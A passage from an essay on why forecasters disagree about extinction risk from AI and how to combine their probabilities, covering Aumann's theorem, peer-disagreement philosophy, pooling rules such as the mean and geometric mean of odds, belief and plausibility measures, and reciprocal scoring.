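Forecasters can also learn from one another. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different evidence and never share it.

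Knowing each other's estimates isn't enough to make two people agree, as a card version of Aumann's example shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Carla and Dan estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. The card is the 1. Carla learns whether it is in the lower pair or the upper pair, so she says one half. Dan learns only whether it is the 4, so he says one third. Carla can work out Dan's estimate because she knows the card isn't the 4, and Dan knows Carla's because she would say one half for either pair.

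But Dan can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Carla would not know whether his probability was one third or, because he had seen the 4, one. Suppose he now announces "one third", which tells everyone that the card isn't the 4. Carla announces "one half" again. She would have said zero if the card were the 3, so Dan rules it out and moves to one half as well.

The general proof starts with all the situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open, sorted into groups that Carla can tell apart. Her probability is common knowledge, so it is the same in every group and must also be the correct probability for all the groups together. The same reasoning applies to Dan's probability. If they share a prior, only one probability is correct for the whole collection, so their probabilities match.

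Of these premises, common knowledge seems the easier one for real forecasters to approximate, since XPT teammates discussed their forecasts for months. But Aumann's theorem requires people to trust the numbers they hear, and some XPT answers were careless enough to be incoherent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that the obstacles to sharing data also make it hard to turn honest probabilities into common knowledge.

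A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Someone who has seen one head and someone who has seen three heads and a tail will both give a two-thirds chance of heads next. A listener who hears "two thirds" once can't tell how far to revise their own estimate. Under Aumann's premises, the two would keep exchanging revised numbers until they agreed. The XPT's superforecasters and experts had time for many such exchanges, and the superforecasters' median ended slightly further from the experts' original view than it began.

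The common prior is harder to defend. Aumann attributes the case for it to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He thought this evidence inconclusive, since each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, adds that the proof also tacitly assumes it is common knowledge between the two people that they share a prior and that both update on it correctly.

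Different information alone therefore can't explain a lasting gap between forecasters whose numbers really are common knowledge. Cowen and Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (quoted in Econlib 2015). A superforecaster who says the experts know more about AI, but still doesn't move toward their forecasts, must think the experts started from the wrong prior or reasoned badly from it.

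### Where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that A and B can't rationally stop at saying they have different priors, because each must also have some view of how they came by those priors.

Hanson imagines a person who does not yet know which prior she will have, and asks what she should believe. He calls these beliefs her *pre-prior*. They cover the genes, upbringing and culture that shape people's priors, as well as the events the priors are about. His central condition, *pre-rationality*, requires her actual prior to match her pre-prior after she updates it on which prior each person received.

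Suppose that A's 20% and B's 0.12% are pure priors. Hanson's condition then requires A's pre-prior to give extinction a 20% chance if she gets the worried prior and B the sceptical one, and a 0.12% chance if the priors are swapped. So she must believe that AI would be less dangerous if the priors had been swapped. If she thinks the swap would make no difference to the danger, she violates the condition, because the two probabilities would have to be equal.

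The condition is hard to satisfy with any ordinary account of where attitudes come from. Hanson says that if a gene for optimism exists, two sisters had the same chance of inheriting it, and neither was more likely to inherit it in a world where optimism was justified. If A claimed that her years of work with AI systems gave her better instincts than B's, Hanson would count whatever she learned in those years as information, which Aumann's theorem already covers.

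Hanson's argument depends on pre-rationality, which a critic can reject. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls his paper worth careful consideration but "not clearly right". A might reply that she had no beliefs before she had beliefs, so her prior has nothing to be consistent with. Few philosophers or economists have taken up the question. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, written twelve years after the paper was published, Hanson reports eight rejections and 17 citations. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't determine where a shared prior should lie. It gives A a reason to doubt her 20% and B a reason to doubt his 0.12%, but it gives neither a reason to prefer a particular number in between.

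### How far to move towards an equal

Philosophers have debated a simpler case, in which two people, called *epistemic peers*, have the same evidence and consider each other equally good at judging it. In an example from Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence*, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45, and they have been right equally often in past disagreements. Most people think that both should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

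The *equal weight view* extends this verdict to peers in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it into three premises: a peer's disagreement is a reason to think you are mistaken; that reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you to think you are right; and you may discount the peer's opinion only on grounds independent of the dispute.

Thomas Kelly once denied that a peer's disagreement is evidence about the disputed claim, because the peer's belief is only a result of evidence you already have, and counting it would count that evidence twice. He gave up this position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. There he imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues, all of whom independently declare it unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain of the proof, because she knows she sometimes makes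 mistakes.

Whether a peer's opinion should count for as much as one's own is more contested. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that it should, using an example in which you and a friend judge the same long series of horse races. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident that you are right whenever the two of you disagree. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right about seventy times and would conclude that you are the better judge, without learning the result of any race. Elga calls this absurd and infers that you should have been 50% confident each time.

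Giving two opinions equal weight does not always mean averaging them. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident of a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident of the same dosage. The doctor should become more confident, since the colleague has checked the reasoning and reached the same answer.

Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant as soon as people have reacted to it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they meet and settle on 80%, their new belief is reasonable under the equal weight view, although neither has any good ground for it. Under Kelly's alternative, the *total evidence view*, they should weigh the original evidence together with both of their judgments of it. As the number of peers grows, their opinions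 count for more and can eventually outweigh everything else, provided they reached them independently. Forecasters who have read the same few books and argued in the same teams are far from independent, so the opinions of eighty experts count for far less than eighty independent opinions would.

Kelly's view describes what a reasonable person would believe, but it is hard to apply during a dispute because A and B would each claim to be the one who read the evidence correctly. An outsider who can't judge the arguments has only A's and B's opinions to go on, and Kelly agrees that the outsider may reasonably split the difference if A and B are equally well informed.

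The requirement of independent grounds is meant to stop people from reasoning, "She says $45, the answer is $43, so she must have slipped." Christensen tests it with a harder version of the restaurant case. You work out the bill on paper, check it repeatedly with a calculator and always get $43, while your friend claims to have done the same and always got $45. Many people feel that you should barely lower your confidence in $43, which seems to break the rule. Christensen suggests that you do have an independent ground. Two clear-headed people who check this thoroughly almost never get different answers, so one of you is probably joking, lying or impaired, and you can rule that out more easily for yourself than for your friend.

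Disputes about AI risk offer fewer independent grounds for judging who is more reliable. In Elga's example of such a dispute, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's view. Elga says that if Ann also sets aside every connected question, she has no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability. The XPT's experts and superforecasters likewise disagreed about both extinction and explosive economic growth, and each group could cite the other's answer to one question as a reason to distrust its answer to the other question.

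Christensen doubts that this is enough for Ann to dismiss Beth's view. If Ann thinks that intelligence, honesty and knowledge of the arguments lead people to correct answers, and she grants Beth all three, she has a reason to take Beth seriously that doesn't depend on their views about abortion. Superforecasters can similarly point to their records on short-run questions, but the two groups also disagree about whether such records mean much for forecasts about the year 2100.

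### Whether the evidence allows more than one answer

Kelly also argues that the equal weight view depends on the *uniqueness thesis*, the claim that a body of evidence makes only one level of confidence in a proposition rational. If one person is 70% confident and another slightly less, and both know that either level is reasonable on their shared evidence, he sees no reason for either to change their confidence. In Bayesian terms, uniqueness means that only one prior is rational. Most Bayesians don't accept a claim that strong, and many allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability.

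Richard Feldman and Roger White have argued for uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports at most one rational attitude towards a claim. Gideon Rosen has argued against it, on the ground that jurors can disagree about a hard case without any of them being unreasonable. *Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010) argues that peers may rationally see themselves as having different evidence even when they know they share every relevant consideration. Christensen thinks moving towards a peer's view can be right even if uniqueness is false, and Elga doesn't mention uniqueness in his horse-race argument.

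Rejecting uniqueness does not by itself make a 208-fold gap reasonable. Kelly's example concerns two people who nearly agree, and it is easy to accept that evidence can't distinguish 70% from 68%. Calling both 20% and 0.12% reasonable is a much bolder claim. It implies that a rational person who knew everything known about AI could treat extinction either as a leading concern or as a remote possibility. Someone might defend that, perhaps because the evidence is so thin.

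### Evidence, priors, standards and temperament

Bayes' rule divides a gap between forecasters into differences in priors and differences in likelihood ratios, but people's likelihood ratios differ for several reasons. *Evidence* is what a person has observed, read or been told, and a difference in evidence should disappear when people share what they know. A *standard of argument* is how much weight a person gives to a kind of reasoning, such as a chain of plausible steps about a technology that doesn't exist yet. *Temperament* is a stable disposition that moves a person's forecasts across unrelated questions, whatever the evidence. It can raise someone's priors or make every alarming report seem more telling, so researchers can't detect it from a single forecast and have to compare the same person's answers on unrelated subjects.

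These differences are usually clear, but some cases are hard to classify. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen suggested that a person may have an insight that she can't communicate. For example, an engineer may have a sense of how AI systems fail that she can't put into words. It is evidence because it came from experience, but she can't pass it on through discussion, and to her teammates it looks just like a prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Feldman replies that someone who disagrees with her may have private insights too, so she needs a special reason to trust her own more.

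People can also disagree about what counts as evidence. The XPT expert and superforecaster who argued over Toby Ord's book had access to the same text but applied different standards of evidence, although each might have described the other as ignoring the facts.

Someone with a low prior and someone with a strict standard of evidence can make the same forecast. Suppose one person starts at odds of 1 in 1,000 and multiplies them by ten after hearing a speculative argument, while another starts at 1 in 100 and gives such arguments no weight. Both end up at 1 in 100. A second, equally strong speculative argument would separate them, because the first person would move to 1 in 10 and the second would stay at 1 in 100.

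Temperament can affect what evidence a person has. Aumann reports a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. Someone who avoids reading about disasters knows less about them. If her forecast changes after she reads about them, the immediate cause of the disagreement was missing evidence, even though her temperament explains why it was missing.

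The optimism of Hanson's sister is hard to classify as either temperament or a prior, because inherited optimism would act as a high or low prior on every question she considers. It counts as temperament if it shifts her forecasts about asteroids, elections and her own health as well as AI, and as a prior about AI if it shifts only her AI forecasts.

Caution is just as ambiguous. Kelly imagines two people with the same evidence about tomorrow's weather, one of whom concludes that it will rain while the other wants slightly more evidence first. He doubts that the cautious one is any less reasonable. She may have a considered view about how much evidence a conclusion needs, or she may dislike committing herself. Her caution favours neither answer if she would also want more evidence before concluding that it will stay dry, but it is a matter of temperament if she hesitates only over bad news,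 on any subject.

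## Combining forecasts that are far apart

An official setting a budget may be unable to tell whether the forecasters disagree because of evidence, priors or temperament, but she still needs a forecast to plan with. *Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one. Every common pooling rule turns forecasts of 40% and 50% into about 45%, but when one forecast is two hundred times the other, the result depends mostly on the rule.

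### Four rules and one panel

In the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the sceptics finished at a 0.12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the worried group finished at 20%. Suppose that eleven sceptics each say exactly 0.12% and eleven worried people each say exactly 20%.

The *arithmetic mean* adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people, *n*:

(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* = (11 × 0.12% + 11 × 20%) / 22 = 10.06%

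The *median* is the middle forecast when all are sorted from lowest to highest. With twenty-two forecasters, there is no single middle forecast, and here the eleventh is 0.12% and the twelfth is 20%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows the usual convention and averages the two, but any number between them also has eleven forecasts on each side.

The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the *n*th root:

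pooled odds = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The two camps' odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, so the pooled odds are √(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of 1.70%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this rule averaging log odds.

*Extremizing* pushes a pooled forecast further from 50% by raising its odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

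With an illustrative exponent of 2.5, the 1.70% becomes about 0.004%, thirty times lower than anyone on the panel believes.

Now suppose the organisers recruit one more person, who agrees with one of the camps:

| Rule | 11 against 11 | One more sceptic | One more worried person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | 9.63% | 10.49% |
| Median | undetermined | 0.12% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.70% | 1.52% | 1.91% |
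| Extremized, *a* = 2.5 | 0.004% | 0.003% | 0.005% |

People often choose the median because no single outlier can move it far. This is true when most forecasts are near the middle, but when a panel is split into two equal camps, one person switching camps can move the median a long way.

### When each rule makes sense

The arithmetic mean is appropriate when a reader doesn't know which of several models is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a reader who thinks one expert has taken everything into account and the others have nothing to add, but can't tell which expert that is. If she gives each camp a 50% chance of being right, her probability of extinction is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, which is the arithmetic mean of the two forecasts.

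Averaging log odds suits people who have the same evidence but interpret it differently. By Bayes' rule, each person's log odds are the log of their prior odds plus the logs of their likelihood ratios. Averaging them gives the forecast of an imaginary person whose prior odds and likelihood ratios are the geometric means of the panel's. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) recommend this method, called geometric pooling, for groups that have already shared their information. Averaging can also give the right answer by luck, when errors cancel. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), two people with separate evidence each report log odds twice as far from zero as they should. The average of their reports equals the sum of the log odds they should have reported, which is the right answer.

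Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example in which two people each see a different flip of the same coin, whose bias is unknown, and both flips land heads. As in Aumann's coin example, each person puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds, but someone who had seen both flips would put it at three-quarters. Each forecast includes the prior, so averaging them counts the prior twice and gives the evidence too little weight.

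This reasoning justifies moving away from the prior, which need not be 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, point out that in Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. The difference is enormous for the panel. Suppose everyone had started at 0.1% before looking at any evidence. The pooled odds of 0.0173 are about 17 times the starting odds, and raising that factor to the power 2.5 gives:

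0.001 × 17.3^2.5 ≈ 1.25

The same exponent turns 1.70% into either 0.004% or 56%, depending on the probability the forecasters started from, and nobody agrees on what that starting probability should be for extinction from AI.

Forecasters on AI risk share most of their sources, so the panel's evidence isn't independent. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces the need to extremize the combined forecast and can even require moving it back towards the prior. If all 22 forecasters had independent evidence, the correct method would be to multiply their likelihood ratios. Starting from a prior of 50%, this would make the odds of extinction about 2 in 10³⁹, while starting from 0.1% would make extinction practically certain.

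*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) also links the choice between the mean and the geometric mean to scoring rules. An official could simply pick a panellist at random and adopt that person's forecast. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean guarantees the biggest improvement on this strategy. Reporting 10.06% lowers her expected penalty by 0.0099 whether or not extinction happens. Under the *logarithmic score*, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the best rule is the geometric mean of odds, and reporting 1.70% improves her expected score by 0.095 either way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between low and extremely low probabilities, which barely affects the Brier score.

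### Updating, dividing the question and near-vetoes

Suppose the panel learns something that everyone agrees is ten times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The sceptics move from 0.12% to 1.2% and the worried camp from 20% to 71.4%, and their mean becomes 36.3%. If the organisers had averaged the original forecasts first, getting 10.06%, and then updated that figure, they would have got 52.8%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 14.8% in either order, because multiplying everyone's odds by ten multiplies their geometric mean by ten. Dietrich and List call this property *external Bayesianity*. They warn that without it, someone could influence the result by choosing when to release information.

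The mean can still be used if the camps' weights are updated along with their forecasts. The worried camp thought this evidence about 2.8 times as probable as the sceptics did, so a reader who began by trusting the camps equally should now give the worried camp 73% of the weight. Weighting the updated forecasts this way gives 52.8% again. The mismatch arose only because the organisers kept the weights equal after the evidence had favoured one camp.

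Geometric pooling has trouble with questions that have more than two answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. The organisers can rescale the numbers to add up to 100%, but then the answer to one question depends on what else they ask. Suppose they split survival into futures with and without explosive economic growth, and the sceptics give explosive growth a 10% chance if humanity survives, while the worried camp gives it 90%. The panel's pooled probability of extinction rises from 1.70% to 2.8%, although nobody has changed their mind about extinction. The arithmetic mean stays at 10.06%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes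 that, with three or more possible outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that avoid this problem and also keep a unanimous forecast unchanged.

The mean can make unrelated events look connected, one of the objections listed in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017). Suppose every panellist thinks two disasters are independent, and each camp gives each disaster its usual probability. The mean forecast for both happening is 2%, about twice the result of multiplying the mean forecast for each, 10.06%, by itself. This is a flaw if the disasters are unrelated, but it is reasonable if the doubt is about which camp to trust, because the first disaster would make the worried camp more credible about the second.

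Under geometric pooling, one very small probability can nearly override all the other forecasts. If one sceptic lowers her answer from 0.12% to one in a billion, the pooled forecast falls from 1.70% to 0.91%. If she says zero, as some XPT participants did, the pooled forecast is zero whatever the other 21 think. The mean has the opposite weakness, because it barely changes when small probabilities get much smaller. If all eleven sceptics lowered their answers to one in a billion, the mean would fall only from 10.06% to 10%.

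Defenders of geometric pooling think an extreme number often deserves this influence, because a careful person wouldn't give it without good reason. In a reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a commenter simulated experts who observed the same process at different, unknown times. Later observers knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. But the simulated process started at 50%. In the original post's counterexample, one expert gives a particular sequence of twenty coin flips its ordinary chance of about one in a million, and another gives it 10%. The 10% forecast is less extreme, but it comes from the expert who claims to know something special about the coin.

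Extremizing faces a further objection. According to *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018), if a pooled forecast isn't a weighted mean of the individual ones, there is another forecast that every panellist expects to be more accurate. All 22 would expect 0.12% to score better than the extremized 0.004%. The geometric mean avoids this objection on a single yes-or-no question, since 1.70% is also the weighted mean that gives the worried camp 8% of the weight and the sceptics 92%. The objection is weaker if the panellists hold separate evidence, because each might change her forecast after learning what the others know.

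### Tests on questions that resolved

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, compared pooling rules on forecasts from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and its extremized version had the best Brier score. A later theoretical paper, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), found that a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm when people have different information.

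Newer tests mostly favour the same rules by small margins. On 847 resolved questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Extremizing with an exponent of 2.5 improved the Brier score to 0.115 but worsened the logarithmic score, because it made some wrong forecasts more confident. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled the first thirty forecasts on each question in a tournament and found that the median generally beat the mean. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, pooled the forecasts of three language models. Two geometric rules scored 0.194 and the median 0.197, too small a difference to tell them apart with standard errors of more than 0.02. More complicated methods often do worse than a plain average because they overfit past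 questions.

None of this shows which rule to use for extinction. When forecasts are in the middle of the scale, the rules give nearly the same answer. For 30% and 60%, the mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 44.5%. A rule that scores better by a few thousandths on such questions hasn't been tested where the two rules differ by a factor of six. It would also take many questions to detect a mistake with the Brier score. If the true probability is 1.70%, someone who reports 10.06% scores only about 0.007 worse per question on average than someone who reports the true probability.

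The geometric mean of odds may also have performed better because Metaculus users tend to overestimate how often the events they are asked about will happen. When most forecasts are below 50%, it is usually lower than the arithmetic mean, so it partly corrects this bias. That reason doesn't apply to extinction forecasts, because nobody knows whether they are too high or too low. The best exponent for extremizing also depends on how underconfident a group is, which changes over time. Metaculus forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards. Any exponent for extinction forecasts would have to be guessed or taken from other questions.

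### Giving some forecasters more weight

All these rules can give some people more influence than others. In a weighted mean, each forecast is multiplied by a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In weighted geometric pooling, the weights are the powers to which the odds are raised. The geometric result is much more sensitive to them on this panel:

| Weight on the worried camp | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
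|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10.06% | 1.70% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

On Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score of every rule for combining them, and the gain was larger than that from switching from the mean to the geometric mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* tested keeping only the third or two-thirds of forecasts that ranked highest on different quality indicators. Some selections beat the full group's mean, but fewer beat its median. Both approaches rely on resolved questions to show which weights work.

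Dietrich and List warn that a weighted mean can become incoherent if the weights change from one event to another. The pooled probabilities of two outcomes that can't both happen may no longer add up to the pooled probability that one of them happens. This problem can arise if AI specialists get more weight on AI and nuclear specialists get more weight on nuclear war, even though that weighting seems natural.

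Equal weighting also makes the mean depend on who was invited. The panel has eleven people on each side because the institute recruited from both extremes. If it had invited twenty sceptics and two worried people, the mean would have been 1.9%, even though the evidence about AI would have been the same.

### Ranges, belief and plausibility

One option is to report only the full range, from 0.12% to 20%. This shows the full extent of the disagreement, but the two most extreme forecasters determine the endpoints. On the XPT's question about extinction from AI, the full range would run from zero to near certainty. Shared evidence can also widen a range as well as narrow it.

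In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines that someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the *belief* in a star is one in six. Only two sides are known to be blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the *plausibility* is four in six. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, the share of stars among the sides they have seen.

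Lohn describes a forecaster's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then:

belief = *C*

plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

A probability of 25% could mean *C* = 0.25 and *N* = 0.75, with no ignorance, or *C* = 0.001 and *N* = 0.003, with 99.6% ignorance. Lohn shows that the institute's two camps, which began at 0.1% and 25%, could have the same belief in catastrophe (0.05%) and disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. He doubts they meant this, since the two sides gave different arguments, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle this.

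Lohn combines independent experts' forecasts by multiplying their numbers. For two people, one from each camp, who admit no ignorance, agreement on catastrophe is 0.0012 × 0.2 = 0.00024 and agreement on no catastrophe is 0.9988 × 0.8 = 0.799. The remaining 0.2007 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance. If the analyst instead treats the certainty each person didn't assign to catastrophe as ignorance, there is no conflict.

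| What the rest of each forecast means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.024% | 20.1% |
| Ignorance | Either | 20.1% | 100% |

The same two forecasts produce beliefs that differ by a factor of more than 800. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask people directly how strong they think the evidence is on each side, which would remove some of the guesswork but still leave a choice between rules. He admits that the methods can give "strange and varied outcomes" and that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. For experts who have read the same articles, he suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives the familiar 1.70% if nobody admits ignorance. Unlike Dietrich and List, he uses "external Bayesianity" to mean that the order in which an analyst combines the experts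 doesn't matter.

### What a policymaker would do

Suppose a government values the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, an arbitrary figure, and can fund a programme that would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worth up to 0.1 × $100 trillion × the probability of catastrophe:

| Rule | Probability | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Median with one more worried person | 20% | $2 trillion |
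| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | $1 trillion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.70% | $170 billion |
| Median with one more sceptic | 0.12% | $12 billion |
| Extremized, *a* = 2.5 | 0.004% | $0.4 billion |

If the programme costs $500 billion, an official who uses the mean should fund it and one who uses the geometric mean should not. An official who is given a range still has to decide whether the probability is above 5%, because that determines whether the programme is worth funding. One who always acts on plausibility is in effect using the top of the range, and one who acts only on belief is using the bottom.

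A decision doesn't require a precise number, though. If the programme cost $5 billion, even the sceptics' forecast would justify it, and if it cost $3 trillion, even the worried camp's forecast wouldn't. The pooling rule affects the decision only when the cost is between $12 billion and $2 trillion.

In that interval, the arithmetic mean has an advantage because the expected benefit rises in proportion to the probability. If each camp has an even chance of being right, the mean gives the programme's correct value, the average of $2 trillion and $12 billion. An official who prefers 1.70% is acting as if the worried camp had only an 8% chance of being right, and she may have good reasons for that. At a price of $500 billion, the programme is worth funding if she thinks that chance is more than about 25%.

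## Reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting other forecasters

If people answer carelessly because nobody will ever score them, their pooled forecast will be less reliable. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward care on questions that never resolve. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer her prediction is. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the year 2100 or a policy that no government adopted.

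If a forecaster believes that the other team is skilled and is trying to find the truth, she has no better guide to its answer than her own best estimate of the truth. She should therefore work out that estimate and report it. The method depends on this belief about the other team.

### Older ways to pay for answers nobody can check

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters, much like a newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes compared to the stock market in 1936. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average choice. To win, a reader had to ignore her own taste and pick the faces she expected others to pick, knowing that they were doing the same. Keynes was complaining that investors guess one another's opinions instead of working out what a company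 is worth. Reciprocal scoring encourages this kind of guessing on purpose, in the hope that everyone will expect everyone else to say what is true.

*Output agreement* is the simplest form of this idea. Two people answer the same question, and each earns more the closer their answers are. In 2014 Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen showed that, in equilibrium, the players' answers reflect what they know in common, because information that only one of them has doesn't help in matching the other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, classifies reciprocal scoring as output agreement between groups.

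Under Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004), each respondent instead gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of a panel will put the risk from AI above 5%, and 30% of the panel do. Those who gave the high answer score ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41, and the rest score ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so each expects the panel to underestimate how common their own opinion is, which makes honesty look like the best strategy. A minority can therefore do well without pretending to agree with the majority. But the method rewards people for saying what they think, which can still be wrong.

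### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They each win a large prize if all three answers match, and nothing otherwise.

A set of answers is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. This game has three equilibria in which the players win the prize: all say zero, all say 100 million, or all say 500 million. The organisers want the last one, but they can't offer a bonus for it because they don't know that serious modelling leads to 500 million, and are running the tournament to find out.

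To rule out the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know at least one player does. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer, which amounts to a common prior. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling and saying 500 million.

These assumptions don't fully rule out laziness. If Bob and Charlie both say zero, they win nothing, but neither can win by switching to 500 million alone. The other would still say zero, so switching would only waste his time. Real tournaments make this worse by using the other team's median as the target. One forecaster like Anna can't move the median of a team of twelve. If her eleven teammates all give the same lazy answer, the other team earns most by predicting it.

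Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, raises a similar worry that good forecasters who know many of the others are poor will converge on the poor forecasters' answer. The method therefore needs people who are good, know that the others are good, and know that the others know it. The post includes a joke that Tetlock wrote his books about superforecasters to create this common knowledge.

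The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer is plausible for next week's oil price, but much less so for extinction from AI. After months of work, the XPT's experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight on the probability of that extinction.

### Effort, evidence and the best forecast

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, adapted from work by the economists David Myatt and Chris Wallace. Call the true answer θ. Each forecaster chooses an amount of effort *e*, which costs her *C*(*e*), and receives a piece of evidence θᵢ. The evidence is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/*e*, so more effort brings it closer to the truth on average. She then reports a forecast *f*. If *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, her payoff is:

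*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

Here α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the strength of the reward for matching the others. To find her best forecast, take expected values given her evidence, differentiate with respect to *f* and set the result to zero:

α(*f* − E[θ]) + π(*f* − E[*f̄*]) = 0

*f* = (αE[θ] + πE[*f̄*]) / (α + π)

A forecaster's best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. The 2021 paper leaves out the division by α + π, which Karger and colleagues restored in their 2022 paper on existential risk.

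In the model, a forecaster's best estimate of θ is also her best estimate of the other forecasters' average report. She starts with no opinion about θ, so her best estimate of it is her evidence, θᵢ. If all the others report their own evidence, their errors cancel and their average is θ, so her best estimate of that average is also θᵢ. She therefore reports θᵢ, which is what she believes.

The model also shows why the prize should make forecasters work harder. When everyone reports honestly, a forecaster's expected loss is (α + π)/*e* + *C*(*e*), which is smallest when the cost of a little more effort equals (α + π)/*e*². The effort she chooses therefore rises with π, and if every unit of effort costs the same, quadrupling α + π doubles her effort. Without the prize, only her own interest in the truth would motivate her.

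All this assumes that everyone's evidence is independent and correct on average. Suppose instead that everyone's evidence is ten points too high and only one forecaster realises it. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, so that π = 9α, she corrects her forecast by one point, leaving nine points of error.

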